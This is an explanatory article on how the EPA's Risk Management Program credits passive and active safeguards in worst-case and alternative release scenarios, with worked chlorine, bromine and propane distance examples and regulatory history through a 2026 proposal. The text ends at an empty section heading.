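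EPA's *Active mitigation systems (e.g., scrubbers) and alternative release scenarios* deals with a wastewater plant whose chlorine scrubber was designed to stop any release from reaching the endpoint offsite. The agency does not let the plant count the scrubber in its worst-case scenario. The plant may count it in the alternative scenario if the scrubber would survive the event that triggers the release and still function.

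The operator must normally choose an alternative scenario that reaches the endpoint offsite, but with the scrubber working, there might not be one. The EPA still requires the plant to analyze and document an alternative scenario, even if the endpoint falls inside its fence.

None of this changes the plant's tier, which doesn't depend on the alternative scenario. An operator who wants to show neighbors how much the active systems help can model a worst-case type of release with those systems working. The EPA allows this as an illustration, but the official worst-case distance stays the same.

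The table gives the position for the main safeguards. Wherever a safeguard counts as mitigation, it must also pass the survival test.

| Safeguard | Worst-case scenario | Alternative scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Dike, containment wall, catch basin or drain | Yes, for liquids | Yes |
| Building enclosure | Yes, but not for flammable gases under pressure | Yes |
| Deeply buried tank or salt dome | Yes, but the operator should assess connected piping | Yes, with the same condition |
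| Double wall on a tank | No, because it prevents a release | No, for the same reason |
| Additive in hydrofluoric acid | Not as mitigation, but the operator may model the mixture | Same |
| Written limit on quantity | Yes, in setting the amount released | Yes |
| High-level alarm or interlock | No, unless a written limit backs it up | The EPA's ruling covers only the worst case |
| Scrubber or flare | No | Yes |
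| Sprinkler, deluge system or water curtain | No | Yes |
| Automatic shutoff or excess-flow valve | No | Yes |

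## How much does a passive barrier change the worst-case distance?

The effect depends mainly on whether the substance escapes as a gas or a liquid. Under the EPA's method, keeping a one-ton chlorine container in a building shortens the worst-case distance by about a quarter. A dike around a 20,000-pound tank of bromine, a liquid that gives off toxic vapor, can shorten it by about four-fifths.

EPA's *Risk Management Program Guidance for Offsite Consequence Analysis* (1999) provides a few equations and printed tables that operators can use to calculate worst-case distances by hand. Operators may use other models, but sections 68.22 and 68.25 of the rule fix most of the assumptions either way.

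### The steps of the calculation

The operator starts with the largest amount that any one vessel or pipe holds, after allowing for written limits, and assumes that all of it escapes at ground level. The operator then works out the release rate, which is the number of pounds that reach the air each minute. A toxic gas escapes over ten minutes, so its rate is the quantity divided by ten. The same rate applies to a gas kept liquid by pressure, such as chlorine in its container. The EPA explained in 1999 that the sudden loss of pressure generally turns such a liquid back into gas within ten minutes. A toxic liquid spills all at once and then evaporates, so its rate depends on the size of the pool.

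The operator then assumes fixed weather, with a wind of 1.5 meters per second (3.4 miles per hour) and "F stability". F is a meteorological class for very stable air, which mixes little and is typical of a clear, still night. The EPA's tables also assume a temperature of 77°F and 50 percent humidity.

An operator who uses a different model must enter the site's highest daily temperature and average humidity from the past three years. The operator may assume a stronger wind or less stable air only if local records show those conditions at all times over the same three years.

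The surroundings matter too, because obstacles stir the air and dilute the gas. The rule classifies a site as "urban" if it has many obstacles nearby, including trees, and "rural" if the ground is flat and open. A plant in a remote forest therefore counts as urban.

The last input is the endpoint. For chlorine and many other toxic substances, the EPA took it from the American Industrial Hygiene Association's emergency planning guidelines. This endpoint is the highest concentration that nearly everyone could breathe for up to an hour without serious or lasting harm, or symptoms that would stop them from protecting themselves. Where there was no guideline, the agency generally used a tenth of the level that federal health researchers considered immediately dangerous to life and health, according to EPA's *References for Consequence Analysis Methods* (1999), the technical appendices to the guidance.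 People at the edge of a toxic worst-case circle should therefore be able to get away, but the danger is greater closer to the release.

The operator then uses the release rate and endpoint to look up the distance. The eight general tables for toxic substances differ by whether the gas is heavier than air, whether the site is rural or urban, and whether the release lasts ten minutes or longer than that. Chlorine, ammonia and sulfur dioxide have their own tables, which the EPA based on more realistic assumptions.

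### A chlorine container, outdoors and indoors

At the water works, a one-ton container outdoors releases 200 pounds of chlorine a minute. If the container is inside a building, the operator may multiply that rate by 0.55, which gives 110 pounds a minute. The nearest rate in the chlorine table is 100 pounds a minute.

| Release rate (pounds per minute) | Distance, rural (miles) | Distance, urban (miles) | What it could represent |
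|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.8 | 0.4 | A 150-pound cylinder outdoors |
| 100 | 2.2 | 0.9 | A one-ton container indoors (110, rounded to the nearest entry) |
| 200 | 3.0 | 1.3 | A one-ton container outdoors |
| 400 | 4.2 | 1.9 | A 4,000-pound vessel outdoors |

In open country, the building cuts the distance from 3.0 miles to 2.2. The release rate falls by 45 percent but the distance by only 27 percent, because distance in this table grows roughly with the square root of the rate. To halve the distance, an operator has to cut the rate to about a quarter. The area inside the circle shrinks by about 46 percent, so if homes are spread evenly around the site, nearly half of those in the original circle fall outside the smaller one.

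The table also shows that other factors can shorten the distance more than the building does. Trees and structures around the site reduce the outdoor distance to 1.3 miles, which is shorter than the indoor distance on open ground. An operator who switched to 150-pound chlorine cylinders would have a distance of 0.8 miles in open country with no barrier.

The 0.55 factor probably overstates the protection an ordinary building provides. The EPA derived it from a British paper by S. R. Porter, who modeled gas releases inside a building of 1,000 cubic meters (about 35,000 cubic feet) at three ventilation rates. The agency chose the lowest rate, one air change every two hours. It describes that rate as representative of specially designed "gas-tight" buildings and says the factor may overstate the protection from a building with more ventilation. Yet the main guidance allows the same factor for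 any fully enclosed space that is not airtight and adjoins the outside air. An ordinary brick shed with a vent would qualify, though its air probably changes much more often than once every two hours.

The worst-case distance also depends on the size of the room. A chlorine room a tenth as big as Porter's building would hold about 3,500 cubic feet, roughly a third of the 11,000 cubic feet of gas from one container. If the gas and air mix evenly, by the tenth minute chlorine would be leaving the room at more than nine-tenths of the rate at which it left the container. The worst-case distance for that room should therefore be close to the outdoor figure of 3.0 miles.

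The EPA tells operators to use a larger factor if doors or windows could be open during a release. They may use a smaller one for a room deep inside a larger building, and should claim no reduction if they have reason to think the building would burst. The EPA suggests site-specific modeling for unusual cases and has published separate factors for chlorine that account for ventilation. An operator who uses the simple factor for a small, drafty room is following the guidance loosely, but an inspector might not notice.

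### The tier changes with the building but not with the scrubber

Suppose the water works stands in open country and the nearest public receptor is a house 2.6 miles away. The operator has already met the accident-history and coordination tests for Program 1, so the tier depends on the worst-case distance.

| Arrangement | Rate the operator must use (pounds per minute) | Worst-case distance (miles) | Tier |
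|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoors, no safeguards | 200 | 3.0 | Program 2 or 3 |
| Outdoors, with a scrubber | 200 | 3.0 | Program 2 or 3 |
| In a building | 110 | 2.2 | Program 1 |
| In a building, with a scrubber | 110 | 2.2 | Program 1 |

The house is inside the 3.0-mile circle but outside the 2.2-mile one, so moving the container indoors puts the process in Program 1 and frees the operator from the EPA's prevention program.

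The operator could instead leave the container outdoors and fit a scrubber that would capture 95 percent of the escaping gas. If it worked, only 10 pounds a minute would reach the air, and the chlorine table gives 0.7 miles for that rate, which would put the house almost two miles outside the circle. But a scrubber is active mitigation, so the operator has to use the full 200 pounds a minute, and the process stays in Program 2 or 3. An operator with the container indoors could remove the scrubber and keep Program 1, since the calculation never included it.

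This example applies only to an unusually isolated site, with no home, school, office or park within 2.2 miles. At a typical town water works, the building shrinks the circle but doesn't change the tier.

### A bromine tank, with and without a dike

Barriers have more effect on liquids, because a liquid can harm people far away only after it evaporates. The EPA estimates how fast a pool evaporates with this formula:

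$$Q = \frac{0.284 \times U^{0.78} \times M^{2/3} \times A \times P}{82.05 \times T}$$

Here Q is the release rate in pounds per minute, U is the wind speed in meters per second, M is the molecular weight of the substance, A is the area of the pool in square feet, P is the vapor pressure in millimeters of mercury, and T is the temperature in kelvin (298 for 77°F). Vapor pressure measures how readily a liquid evaporates. For a given substance in the prescribed weather, only A varies, so the release rate is proportional to the pool's area.

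The EPA combines the fixed terms in the evaporation formula into one number for each substance, so operators don't have to. For bromine, about a tenth of a pound evaporates per minute from each square foot of the pool. The quantity spilled affects the rate only because a bigger spill makes a bigger pool.

The EPA's guidance gives the example of a tank holding 20,000 pounds of bromine. Without a barrier, the spill forms a pool one centimeter deep that covers 3,200 square feet and gives off about 327 pounds of vapor a minute. With a square dike around the tank, ten feet on each side and four feet high, the bromine is a little over a foot deep, the pool covers 100 square feet, and the rate falls to 10 pounds a minute. If the dike were too small to hold the spill, the operator would have to add the area of the overflow to the area of the dike.

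In another version of the example, the same tank is in a shed with a floor of 100 square feet and no dike. The walls keep the pool as small as the dike did. They also shelter it from the wind, so the operator may assume that only a tenth of the vapor reaches the outside air. The distances below come from the EPA's general tables for heavy gases.

| Barrier | Pool (square feet) | Release rate (pounds per minute) | Distance, rural (miles) | Distance, urban (miles) |
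|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,200 | 327 | 14 | 11 |
| Dike | 100 | 10 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Shed | 100 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The shed helps far more with bromine than the building does with chlorine. Walls can only hold some of the chlorine for a while, because they can't slow it down as it bursts out of a pressurized container. With a liquid such as bromine, they also slow evaporation. The EPA assumed that air moves through a building at 0.1 meters per second, which cuts evaporation to about 12 percent of the outdoor rate. Using carbon disulfide as the test liquid, it then calculated that vapor would leak out of the building at a peak of about 6 percent of the outdoor rate, which it raised to 10 percent to be cautious. This calculation, too, assumes a gas-tight building.

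Neither the dike nor the shed removes any bromine. The undiked pool evaporates in about an hour, while the diked one would take 2,000 minutes, or 33 hours. The slower release gives responders time to cover the pool or pump it out, and neighbors time to leave. But the endpoint for bromine assumes an exposure of up to one hour, and the EPA uses the same distance tables for a 33-hour release as for a one-hour release. Someone who stayed at the edge of the 2.7-mile circle all day could breathe the gas for much longer than the endpoint assumes. The worst-case weather is unlikely to last that long, which reduces the problem.

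A dike can do as much for a gas kept liquid by refrigeration. In one of the guidance's examples, 50,000 pounds of refrigerated chlorine spill into a dike of 275 square feet, and the release rate is 73 pounds a minute. Without the dike, the operator would have to treat the chlorine as a gas and assume 5,000 pounds a minute. In open country, the dike cuts the worst-case distance from 14 miles to 1.8. The tank holds 25 times as much chlorine as a one-ton container, yet its worst-case distance is shorter than that of the one-ton container in a building. The dike is useful because cooling the chlorine removes the pressure that would drive it out.

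### Flammable substances and the 1999 amendment

For flammable substances the operator assumes that the vapor cloud explodes, and measures the distance at which the blast pressure falls to one pound per square inch. That is enough to shatter windows and partly demolish houses. The EPA estimates it by converting the fuel into an equivalent weight of TNT:

$$D = 0.0081 \times \left(0.1 \times W \times \frac{H}{4680}\right)^{1/3}$$

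D is the distance in miles, W is the weight of fuel in pounds, and H is the heat the fuel gives off when it burns, in kilojoules per kilogram. 4,680 is the corresponding figure for TNT. The 0.1 means a tenth of the fuel takes part in the explosion. Propane has about ten times the energy of TNT per pound, so with a tenth of it exploding, each pound in the cloud counts as roughly a pound of TNT. For a tank holding 50,000 pounds of propane, the distance is 0.3 miles.

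The explosion distance grows with the cube root of the weight, so even large errors in the inputs change it only modestly. The EPA chose a yield of 10 percent to be cautious, since most major vapor cloud explosions have had yields between 1 and 10 percent. A yield of 1 percent would cut the propane distance by a little over half, to about 0.14 miles. Both distances are far shorter than those for toxic substances, which is why processes with flammables qualify for Program 1 much more easily.

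At first, passive barriers made no difference to this calculation. Under the 1996 rule, the operator had to assume that the whole contents of the largest vessel turned to vapor and exploded. The EPA had assumed that companies typically avoided containment under flammable storage because of the fire risk. The American Petroleum Institute, an oil industry group, challenged the rule in court, arguing that many sites do contain spilled flammable liquids, in ways that keep a fire from reaching the tanks, and that containment leaves less vapor to explode. The EPA settled and published an amendment to the rule on May 26, 1999, less than four weeks before the first plans were due.

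The amendment did not change how the rule treats pressurized gases. For a refrigerated gas behind a dike, only the vapor released in the first ten minutes counts toward the worst case, provided that the pool would be deeper than one centimeter. The same ten-minute limit applies to fuels that are liquid at ordinary temperatures, with or without a barrier.

If the same 50,000 pounds of propane were refrigerated and held inside a dike of 2,000 square feet, the pool would give off about 390 pounds a minute by the EPA's evaporation figure for propane, or 3,900 pounds in ten minutes. The dike would keep 92 percent of the fuel out of the explosion. The worst-case distance would fall by a little more than half, from 0.30 miles to about 0.13, because it varies with the cube root of the weight of fuel that explodes.

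Without a barrier, the rule for ordinary liquids may not reduce the quantity an operator has to count. By the same method, a one-centimeter pool of pentane, a light liquid fuel, evaporates completely in about nine minutes, whatever the size of the spill. The operator therefore has to count all of it unless a dike keeps the pool small.

Operators who had already filed their plans could keep the old figure or recalculate. The EPA called the change a "narrow technical amendment" because it did not alter the number of sites in the program or their basic duties. But the change could have moved a site with a house a quarter of a mile from its propane tank into a less demanding tier.

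### When a smaller vessel becomes the worst case

The worst-case distance grows more slowly than the quantity released, so a release from a small vessel near the fence can reach farther offsite than one from a large vessel in the middle of the property.

Suppose a site keeps 50,000 pounds of propane under pressure 400 yards inside its boundary. The blast distance is about 520 yards, so the blast circle extends about 120 yards past the boundary. A second tank, holding 10,000 pounds and 50 yards from the boundary, has a blast distance of only about 300 yards, but its circle extends about 250 yards past the boundary, so the smaller tank is the worst case.

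A dike can have the same effect. Suppose the bromine site puts a dike around its 20,000-pound tank but keeps a 2,000-pound container nearby without one. The container would release about 33 pounds of bromine a minute, more than three times as much as the diked tank, and its worst-case distance in open country is 4.9 miles. Diking the large tank therefore cuts the site's worst-case distance from 14 miles to 4.9, and the operator can't report the diked tank's 2.7 miles until the small container also has a barrier.

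The operator may need more than one worst-case analysis if vessels at opposite ends of a site would affect different neighbors.

### How uncertain the distances are

The EPA calls its results "rough estimates". It expects the tables to overstate the distance in most cases, because they combine several unfavorable conditions that rarely occur together. But it warns that very hot or highly pressurized processes, or unusual weather such as a temperature inversion, could make a real release go farther than the tables show.

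The agency compared its tables with two computer models, using the same weather and release rates. The EPA developed one, ALOHA, with the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and a consulting firm developed the other, WHAZAN, with the World Bank.

| Release | EPA tables | ALOHA | WHAZAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 pounds of ethylene oxide gas, rural | 3.6 miles | 2.2 miles | 2.7 miles |
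| 20,000 pounds of acrylonitrile liquid, urban, no dike | 2.9 miles | 1.3 miles | 1.0 mile |

For acrylonitrile, the longest distance from the three models is almost three times the shortest. Putting the chlorine container in a building changed its worst-case distance by a factor of less than 1.4. An operator could therefore shorten the distance more by switching models than by enclosing the container. The comparison doesn't show which model is right, because all three are calculations, but it suggests that the tables tend to overestimate distances, as the agency intended.

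A process's tier can depend on how the operator reads the distance table. Under the guidance, operators should use the nearest entry but may interpolate between entries. For the indoor chlorine container, the nearest entry gives 2.2 miles, and interpolating gives almost 2.3. If the nearest house is 2.25 miles away, the process qualifies only if the operator uses the nearest entry.

Estimates of long distances are the least reliable. The EPA has almost no data from experiments or accidents at 25 miles, where its tables end, and it describes results beyond about six to ten miles as very coarse. ALOHA doesn't report distances beyond six miles. The 14-mile estimate for undiked bromine is in the range the EPA calls very coarse, so the dike's real effect could be well above or below four-fifths.

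Comparing two distances from the same model is probably more reliable than using either distance alone, since some of the errors affect both. The EPA suggests that local planners use the relative differences to set priorities among sites, and the same reasoning applies to comparing the chlorine container with and without its building. The tier, though, depends on comparing a modeled distance with the actual distance to a house, so errors in the model don't cancel. If the true distances for the chlorine container were a third shorter than the tables give, about 2.0 miles outdoors and 1.5 indoors, the house at 2.6 miles would be safe either way, but the operator would still need the building to qualify for Program 1.

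## Why does the program favour passive barriers over active ones?

The EPA gave two main reasons in 1996. An accident that breaks a tank can also knock out the power, pipes or people that an active system depends on, and the agency had no affordable way to check how reliable those systems were at tens of thousands of sites. Its first proposal would not have let sites count any safeguard, passive or active, in the worst-case scenario.

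### The 1993 proposal and its critics

In October 1993, the EPA proposed that operators assume a process lost all of its regulated substance at once, in the worst weather, with every safeguard failing, including dikes and buildings. The proposal treated passive and active systems differently only in the more likely scenarios that operators also had to analyze, where they could assume that a dike worked but had to assume that scrubbers, flares and automatic shutoff valves failed.

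The 1993 proposal had no tiers, so every covered site would have had to run the full prevention program. Credit for a dike would have shortened the distance in a site's plan without changing the site's duties.

The agency held four public hearings and a one-day forum on worst-case scenarios, and it received about 770 written comments. Hundreds of commenters objected that a complex plant, with its chemicals spread among many vessels, can't lose everything at once. Some commenters wanted credit for passive barriers, and for active systems with backups. Others cited past catastrophes and argued that a worst case should assume everything fails.

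Water utilities were among the objectors, since many of them store chlorine. In *Policy Principles Regarding Accidental Release of Hazardous Materials* (1994), a letter to the board of the Metropolitan Water District of Southern California, staff argued that a whole tank of chlorine can't evaporate instantly except in the most extreme conditions. They added that imagining unlikely accidents doesn't reduce the risk, makes the program more expensive and frightens people a real release would never reach. The American Water Works Association and some local emergency planners also opposed the definition. According to the staff, the EPA replied that an extreme case would show the public the outer limit of the danger and let people compare sites.

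The board approved a policy of supporting better-grounded definitions of the worst case, such as the one in the EPA's existing guidance for emergency planners, which assumed that a gas escapes over ten minutes. It could instead have opposed publishing any unlikely worst case.

At the same meeting, the board considered a California bill that would have required secondary containment, a second barrier around a hazardous substance, at sites where local officials found enough risk. The board followed its staff's recommendation to oppose the bill. Staff had pointed out that the EPA's 1993 proposal left the choice of such systems to each facility's management "in the first instance." The EPA kept that position for three decades.

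Another state bill took a middle course. In May 1994, it defined the worst case as the loss of the largest tank, or the piping next to it, within ten minutes, with all active systems failing. According to the Metropolitan Water District of Southern California, the definition included no assumption about passive systems. Ten months later, the EPA proposed nearly the same distinction between active and passive systems.

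### The 1995 notice

In March 1995, the EPA asked for a second round of comments in a supplemental notice. The notice reduced the worst case to the contents of the largest vessel or pipe, released over ten minutes. It also moved each kind of safeguard up one step.

| Scenario | 1993 proposal | 1995 notice and 1996 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | No safeguards count | Passive barriers count |
| More likely accidents | Passive barriers count | Passive and active systems count |

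The agency's explanation of the worst case also became clearer. It wrote that operators and the public need to understand how far an uncontrolled major accident could reach, but that no one should plan for emergencies based on the worst case alone. The worst case, alongside the more likely scenarios, was meant to start a conversation between a site and its neighbors.

The notice also proposed the survival test for passive barriers, with two details that would have made it easier to apply but that the final rule left out. The EPA suggested that operators could certify that a barrier met local design standards for natural disasters. If a barrier had an opening to the outside, such as a valve for draining rainwater from a dike, the operator would have to assume that it failed open.

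The EPA considered letting state or local agencies decide whether passive barriers should count, but was wary because this would mean more work for those agencies and different methods in different places. It also asked whether people follow written limits on quantity reliably enough for those limits to count, or whether a mechanical control should back them up.

The same notice introduced the tiers, which made credit for passive barriers matter far more, because a dike could now change an operator's duties. Yet in its reasoning on safeguards, the EPA mostly discussed how realistic the worst case should be, a question left over from the earlier version without tiers. It said much less about whether a dike should free an operator from training and maintenance duties. The agency did see the connection, because in 1996 it cited credit for passive barriers as one way the tiers reflect conditions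 at each site.

### The reasons in the final rule

The notice drew more than 280 comments, and most of those on passive barriers supported credit. The EPA adopted it in June 1996 for three reasons. The agency thought it unrealistic to assume that barriers designed specifically for a catastrophe would fail. It also expected credit to encourage companies to build more of them and to give emergency planners a more realistic scenario to work with.

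None of this distinguishes a passive barrier such as a dike from an active one such as a scrubber. Companies design scrubbers for catastrophes too, and the EPA used the same argument about realism when it agreed to count active systems in the alternative scenario. It needed other reasons to exclude them from the worst-case scenario, and it gave those in different parts of the 1996 preamble.

One reason was that a single event can break both the tank and the system meant to contain the release, as in the EPA's example of the fire-water pipes. Backups don't solve this if they share a weakness. Two pumps on the same water main both stop when the main breaks. The worst case has no specified cause, so an operator can't test a scrubber or a dike against a particular event. But it is easier to judge whether a concrete wall will stand than whether a sensor, a fan, a pump and a generator will all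 start.

The agency also said it wanted the definition to reflect "the potential for failure" of any system that needs human, mechanical or other energy inputs. The test is whether such a system could fail, not how often it does, so it excludes a scrubber that fails once in a thousand attempts as well as one that fails half the time.

The EPA rejected requests from some commenters to broaden its definition of passive barriers. One proposed that a system should not count as active if gravity was its only source of energy. A self-starting water curtain fed by a hilltop tank might then have qualified as passive. Others wanted credit for quench tanks (which cool or dilute a released substance), carbon filter beds and water sprays kept under pressure.

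The most persuasive reason is that active safeguards take more checking. Some commenters wanted the EPA to assign tiers by the results of the alternative scenario, which takes active systems into account. The EPA replied that active equipment may fail, and that counting it would require detailed review by the operator and oversight by the regulator.

Others wanted tiers to depend on how likely a release was at each site. That would require data on the equipment, its maintenance, the operators' performance and the safety systems, and the EPA said such data rarely exist. Filling the gaps with manufacturers' failure rates would add an error of unknown size. The agency concluded that judging likelihood site by site was "neither technically feasible nor cost-effective," and that a defensible analysis could cost more than complying with the rule.

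The EPA had some evidence for this from Delaware, which used a simple scoring system based on risk. The state had fewer than 100 sites, yet the smaller ones struggled with the scores and relied on state officials to tell them whether the rules applied. Delaware advised the EPA not to try the same system nationally. At the time, the EPA expected its rule to cover 66,000 sites, about 62,000 of them outside the chemical and refining industries.

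This argument would hold even if most scrubbers were excellent. An inspector can measure a wall, but checking a scrubber means reading test records, and the results may be different next year. The argument is weaker for a big refinery with its own engineers and years of data. The EPA could perhaps have offered credit for active safeguards to sites willing to pay for an outside review, since its 1995 notice had asked whether qualified third parties might help with compliance in other ways.

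### Does the rule discourage good active systems?

Commenters on the 1993 proposal warned that ignoring well-designed passive barriers would give companies less reason to install them. A few later made a similar argument for active systems that were unlikely to fail. The EPA recorded their argument in one sentence, but it is easy to illustrate with the water works.

Suppose the operator can afford the building or the 95 percent scrubber, but not both. The building shortens the official worst-case distance to 2.2 miles. The scrubber leaves the official distance unchanged, although it would cut the real distance to about 0.7 miles if it worked. An operator who cares mainly about the official figure will choose the building.

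Where the neighbors live determines which choice protects them better. Suppose the scrubber works in 19 of 20 releases, the weather is as bad as the rule assumes, and the wind blows toward a neighbor's house.

| Nearest house | With the building | With the scrubber |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 miles away | Never within the endpoint distance | Within it in 1 release out of 20 |
| 1.5 miles away | Within it in every release | Within it in 1 release out of 20 |

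The building is the better choice for the house at 2.6 miles, and that is where it qualifies the process for Program 1. For the house at 1.5 miles the scrubber is much better, but neither safeguard qualifies the process for Program 1, so the tier gives the operator no reason to prefer the building. The rule more often fails to reward good active systems than it steers operators to the wrong safeguard. Still, the operator near the closer house gets a shorter official distance by buying the building, even though the scrubber is more useful.

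The EPA partly addressed the incentive problem by counting active systems in the alternative scenario. Commenters had argued that this scenario should encourage companies to install more mitigation systems.

This reward depends on somebody seeing the results. In 1996 the agency expected the public to use the plans to press companies to make their plants safer, and it wrote that regulations alone would not guarantee safety. In 1999 Congress restricted access to the distances. In its February 2026 proposal, the EPA explains that the public can read them only in federal reading rooms, unless the company discloses them. A visitor may request the distances for up to ten facilities a year, plus any whose worst case reaches the visitor's own emergency planning district. There are few reading rooms, and the agency says they are generally far from the communities at risk. A good alternative scenario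 probably does little for a company's reputation unless the company publicizes it.

The prevention program better explains the preference for passive barriers. Its training and maintenance duties matter more for a scrubber than for a wall, and the plan must list the mitigation systems in use. If credit for the scrubber moved the process into Program 1, the operator would no longer have to run the program that keeps the scrubber working. A dike needs some care, since someone has to keep its drain valve shut, but unlike a pump, it can survive years of neglect.

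All operators, including those in Program 1, also have a general duty under the Clean Air Act to identify their hazards and to design and maintain a safe facility. This duty took effect without any regulation, and by 1996 the EPA had inspected several sites partly to enforce it.

### From credit to an order of preference

The worst-case rule rewards companies for having a barrier but doesn't require one. In the 1990s some commenters wanted the EPA to make operators look for inherently safer technology, which removes or shrinks a hazard instead of containing it. They argued that the agency's program only controlled hazards that companies had already created. New Jersey required operators to look for safer alternatives under a state law on toxic catastrophes.

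The EPA declined in 1995 and again in the final rule, saying that such studies were costly and worked best while a company was designing a new process, when many companies already did them. A new technology could also move the risk elsewhere. At the water works, for example, switching from one-ton containers to 150-pound cylinders would shorten the worst-case distance, but workers would have to connect about 13 times as many containers, and every connection could leak.

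The agency changed its position in 2017, after a 2013 executive order on chemical safety, and has changed it repeatedly since. The requirement, called the safer technology and alternatives analysis, is part of the process hazard analysis, the study of possible accidents that Program 3 operators must update at least every five years.

| Rule | Who must do the analysis | Who must install a measure |
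|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Nobody | Nobody |
| 2017 | Program 3 processes in paper, petroleum and coal products, and chemicals | Nobody |
| 2019 | Nobody | Nobody |
| 2024 | Program 3 processes in petroleum and coal products, and chemicals | A higher-risk group of those facilities |
| 2026 proposal | New Program 3 processes in any industry | Nobody |

The analysis ranks four kinds of measure. The last column below shows how the worst-case calculation treats each one.

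| Measure, in order of preference | What it means | Examples | Effect on the worst-case distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherently safer | Use less of a substance, replace it, handle it in milder conditions or simplify the process | Smaller vessels, a less toxic chemical | Usually shortens it |
| Passive | A design feature that makes an accident rarer or less harmful without human, mechanical or other energy input | Pressure vessel design, dikes, blast walls | Shortens it only if the feature limits a substance that has already escaped |
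| Active | Equipment that uses energy to detect and respond to a problem | Alarms, gas sensors, automatic shutdown systems | None |
| Procedural | A working practice or policy | Start-up checklists, limits on filling a tank | None, except for a written limit on quantity |

"Passive measure" is a wider term than "passive mitigation" because the analysis is about reducing risk of any kind, while the worst-case calculation assumes the tank has already failed. An operator could therefore meet a duty to install a passive measure by strengthening a vessel, without changing the worst-case distance.

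The analysis and the worst-case calculation differ more in how they treat written limits, such as a policy of keeping a tank half full. The analysis ranks the policy as a last resort because it is a procedural measure, and people forget and break rules. The calculation gives it full credit and assumes the tank holds no more than the limit.

The 2024 rule was also more flexible about active systems. A plant required to install a safeguard could choose a combination of active and procedural measures if they reduced risk at least as much as a passive measure would. The worst-case rule doesn't allow this substitution. Under the 2024 rule, a plant that wanted to substitute had to estimate and compare risk reductions, which the EPA had thought impractical for tens of thousands of sites. This is more plausible for refineries and chemical plants with teams of engineers. A mistaken estimate can leave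 a plant with a weaker safeguard, but the plant stays in Program 3 whatever it chooses and must still follow the prevention program.

### Which plants must install something

The 2024 rule required all Program 3 processes in petroleum and coal products and in chemical manufacturing to do the analysis. It placed further duties on three groups within those industries:

- plants within a mile of another covered plant in either industry;
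- refineries that use hydrofluoric acid in alkylation, a step in making gasoline;
- plants with a reportable accident since their last process hazard analysis.

These plants also had to assess whether inherently safer options were practicable, and to install at least one passive measure, one inherently safer measure, or an equivalent combination of active and procedural measures. The EPA counted 662 facilities in this group in 2023. They had until May 10, 2027 to comply.

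The duty was more modest than critics sometimes imply. A refinery had to consider alternatives to hydrofluoric acid, such as sulfuric acid, but it didn't have to switch, and it could meet the installation duty with a practicable barrier. The EPA found estimates of $50 million to $900 million for changing or replacing a single alkylation unit, so few refineries were likely to choose a new process when a barrier would meet the duty.

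### The 2026 proposal

In February 2026, the EPA proposed to end the duties to install a measure and to assess whether safer options are practicable. Existing plants would no longer have to do the analysis. Companies designing new Program 3 processes would still have to consider measures in the same order and document the results, and they would report why they adopted or rejected safer designs. This would apply to processes that start operating three years after the rule takes effect.

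The agency's main argument is cost. It estimates that installation would cost $168.7 million a year, about two-thirds of the total for the 2024 rule. That averages about $255,000 a year for each of the 662 facilities, though costs would vary enormously. The practicability assessments would cost another $27.0 million a year, while the narrower analysis for new processes would cost $8.8 million. The proposal as a whole, including its changes on audits and public information, would save about $235 million to $240 million a year. These figures are in 2022 dollars and use a 3 percent discount rate.

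The EPA estimates that accidents at the affected facilities caused about $278 million a year in measurable damage from 2014 to 2023. Installation would have to prevent about 60 percent of that damage to cover its cost, or 75 percent if the cost of the required studies is included. The agency says it knows of no data suggesting that the rule would prevent nearly that much.

The EPA also argues that changing a process can introduce new hazards, that managers know their own plants best, and that most of the affected facilities had no reportable accident between 2019 and 2023. Where a plant has a poor record, the agency says it can demand safer technology through enforcement. It also objects that the 2024 rule in effect created extra tiers inside Program 3.

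The same document also contains some evidence for keeping the duty. The 662 facilities are about 6 percent of the program, but they had 91 of the 335 accidents with offsite effects in that decade, or 27 percent. Their rate of such accidents was about six times that of other facilities. Part of the gap exists because the rule selects some plants for having had a recent accident. But the EPA does not dispute that communities near clusters of these plants have had more accidents and more offsite harm than others.

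The comparison with past damage also has a serious gap, because ten years of records can't include a disaster that hasn't happened yet, and the worst-case scenario is meant to make people consider such disasters. The agency concedes that its damage figures leave out some kinds of harm. Among refineries using hydrofluoric acid, 6 of 43 accounted for 89 percent of the damage. The EPA interprets this as evidence that most of them manage the risk well. It could equally mean that serious accidents are rare and very expensive, in which case a decade with little damage is weak evidence that the other 37 are safe.

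When the EPA decided in 1996 not to assign sites to Programs 2 and 3 by their accident records, it wrote that five or even ten years without an accident "may not be indicative of safe operations." It also worried that using the record would tempt operators not to report releases. An enforcement policy that concentrates on plants with accidents has the same weakness, and it usually takes effect after the harm. With the 2024 rule, the EPA had wanted plants to make changes before an accident, without waiting for the agency to bring a case.

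Neither side has good evidence on whether the analysis prevents accidents. In 2019 the EPA dropped the 2017 requirement because places with similar rules had accident rates no lower than the national rate. In 2022 it decided that New Jersey's figures, between zero and two accidents a year in the relevant industries, were too small to support any conclusion. It relied instead on case studies, its technical judgment and the views of researchers and the Chemical Safety Board. In 2026 the EPA cites the shortage of data as a reason to withdraw the requirement. But withdrawing the duty to install before its deadline would remove the best chance to find out whether it works. The proposed reports on new designs would show which options companies choose, but not what would have happened at the older plants.

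The EPA also asked for comment on alternatives. One would keep the installation duty for "heightened risk" facilities, such as those that failed to report accidents, had an accident that injured people offsite or committed several serious violations. Another would let a company ask the EPA Administrator for an exemption by showing that it manages the risk in other ways. A third would go further than the main proposal and drop the analysis even for new processes. It would also make clear that all Program 3 operators must consider passive, active and procedural measures in their hazard studies, without mentioning inherently safer technology.

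If the EPA adopts the proposal as written, an existing refinery will no longer have to install a passive measure. When it calculates how far a worst-case release could reach, it will still be able to count a dike but not a water curtain.

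## What do accidents show about passive and active safeguards?

The EPA's main worry about active systems is that the accident itself can disable them, and official investigations support this. Explosions, floods and falling equipment have knocked out pumps and power when operators needed them. But some active systems have worked well in bad accidents, and a containment wall, which is a passive safeguard, has collapsed. Published reliability figures also don't show that every passive barrier is more reliable than every active system.

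### Published failure figures

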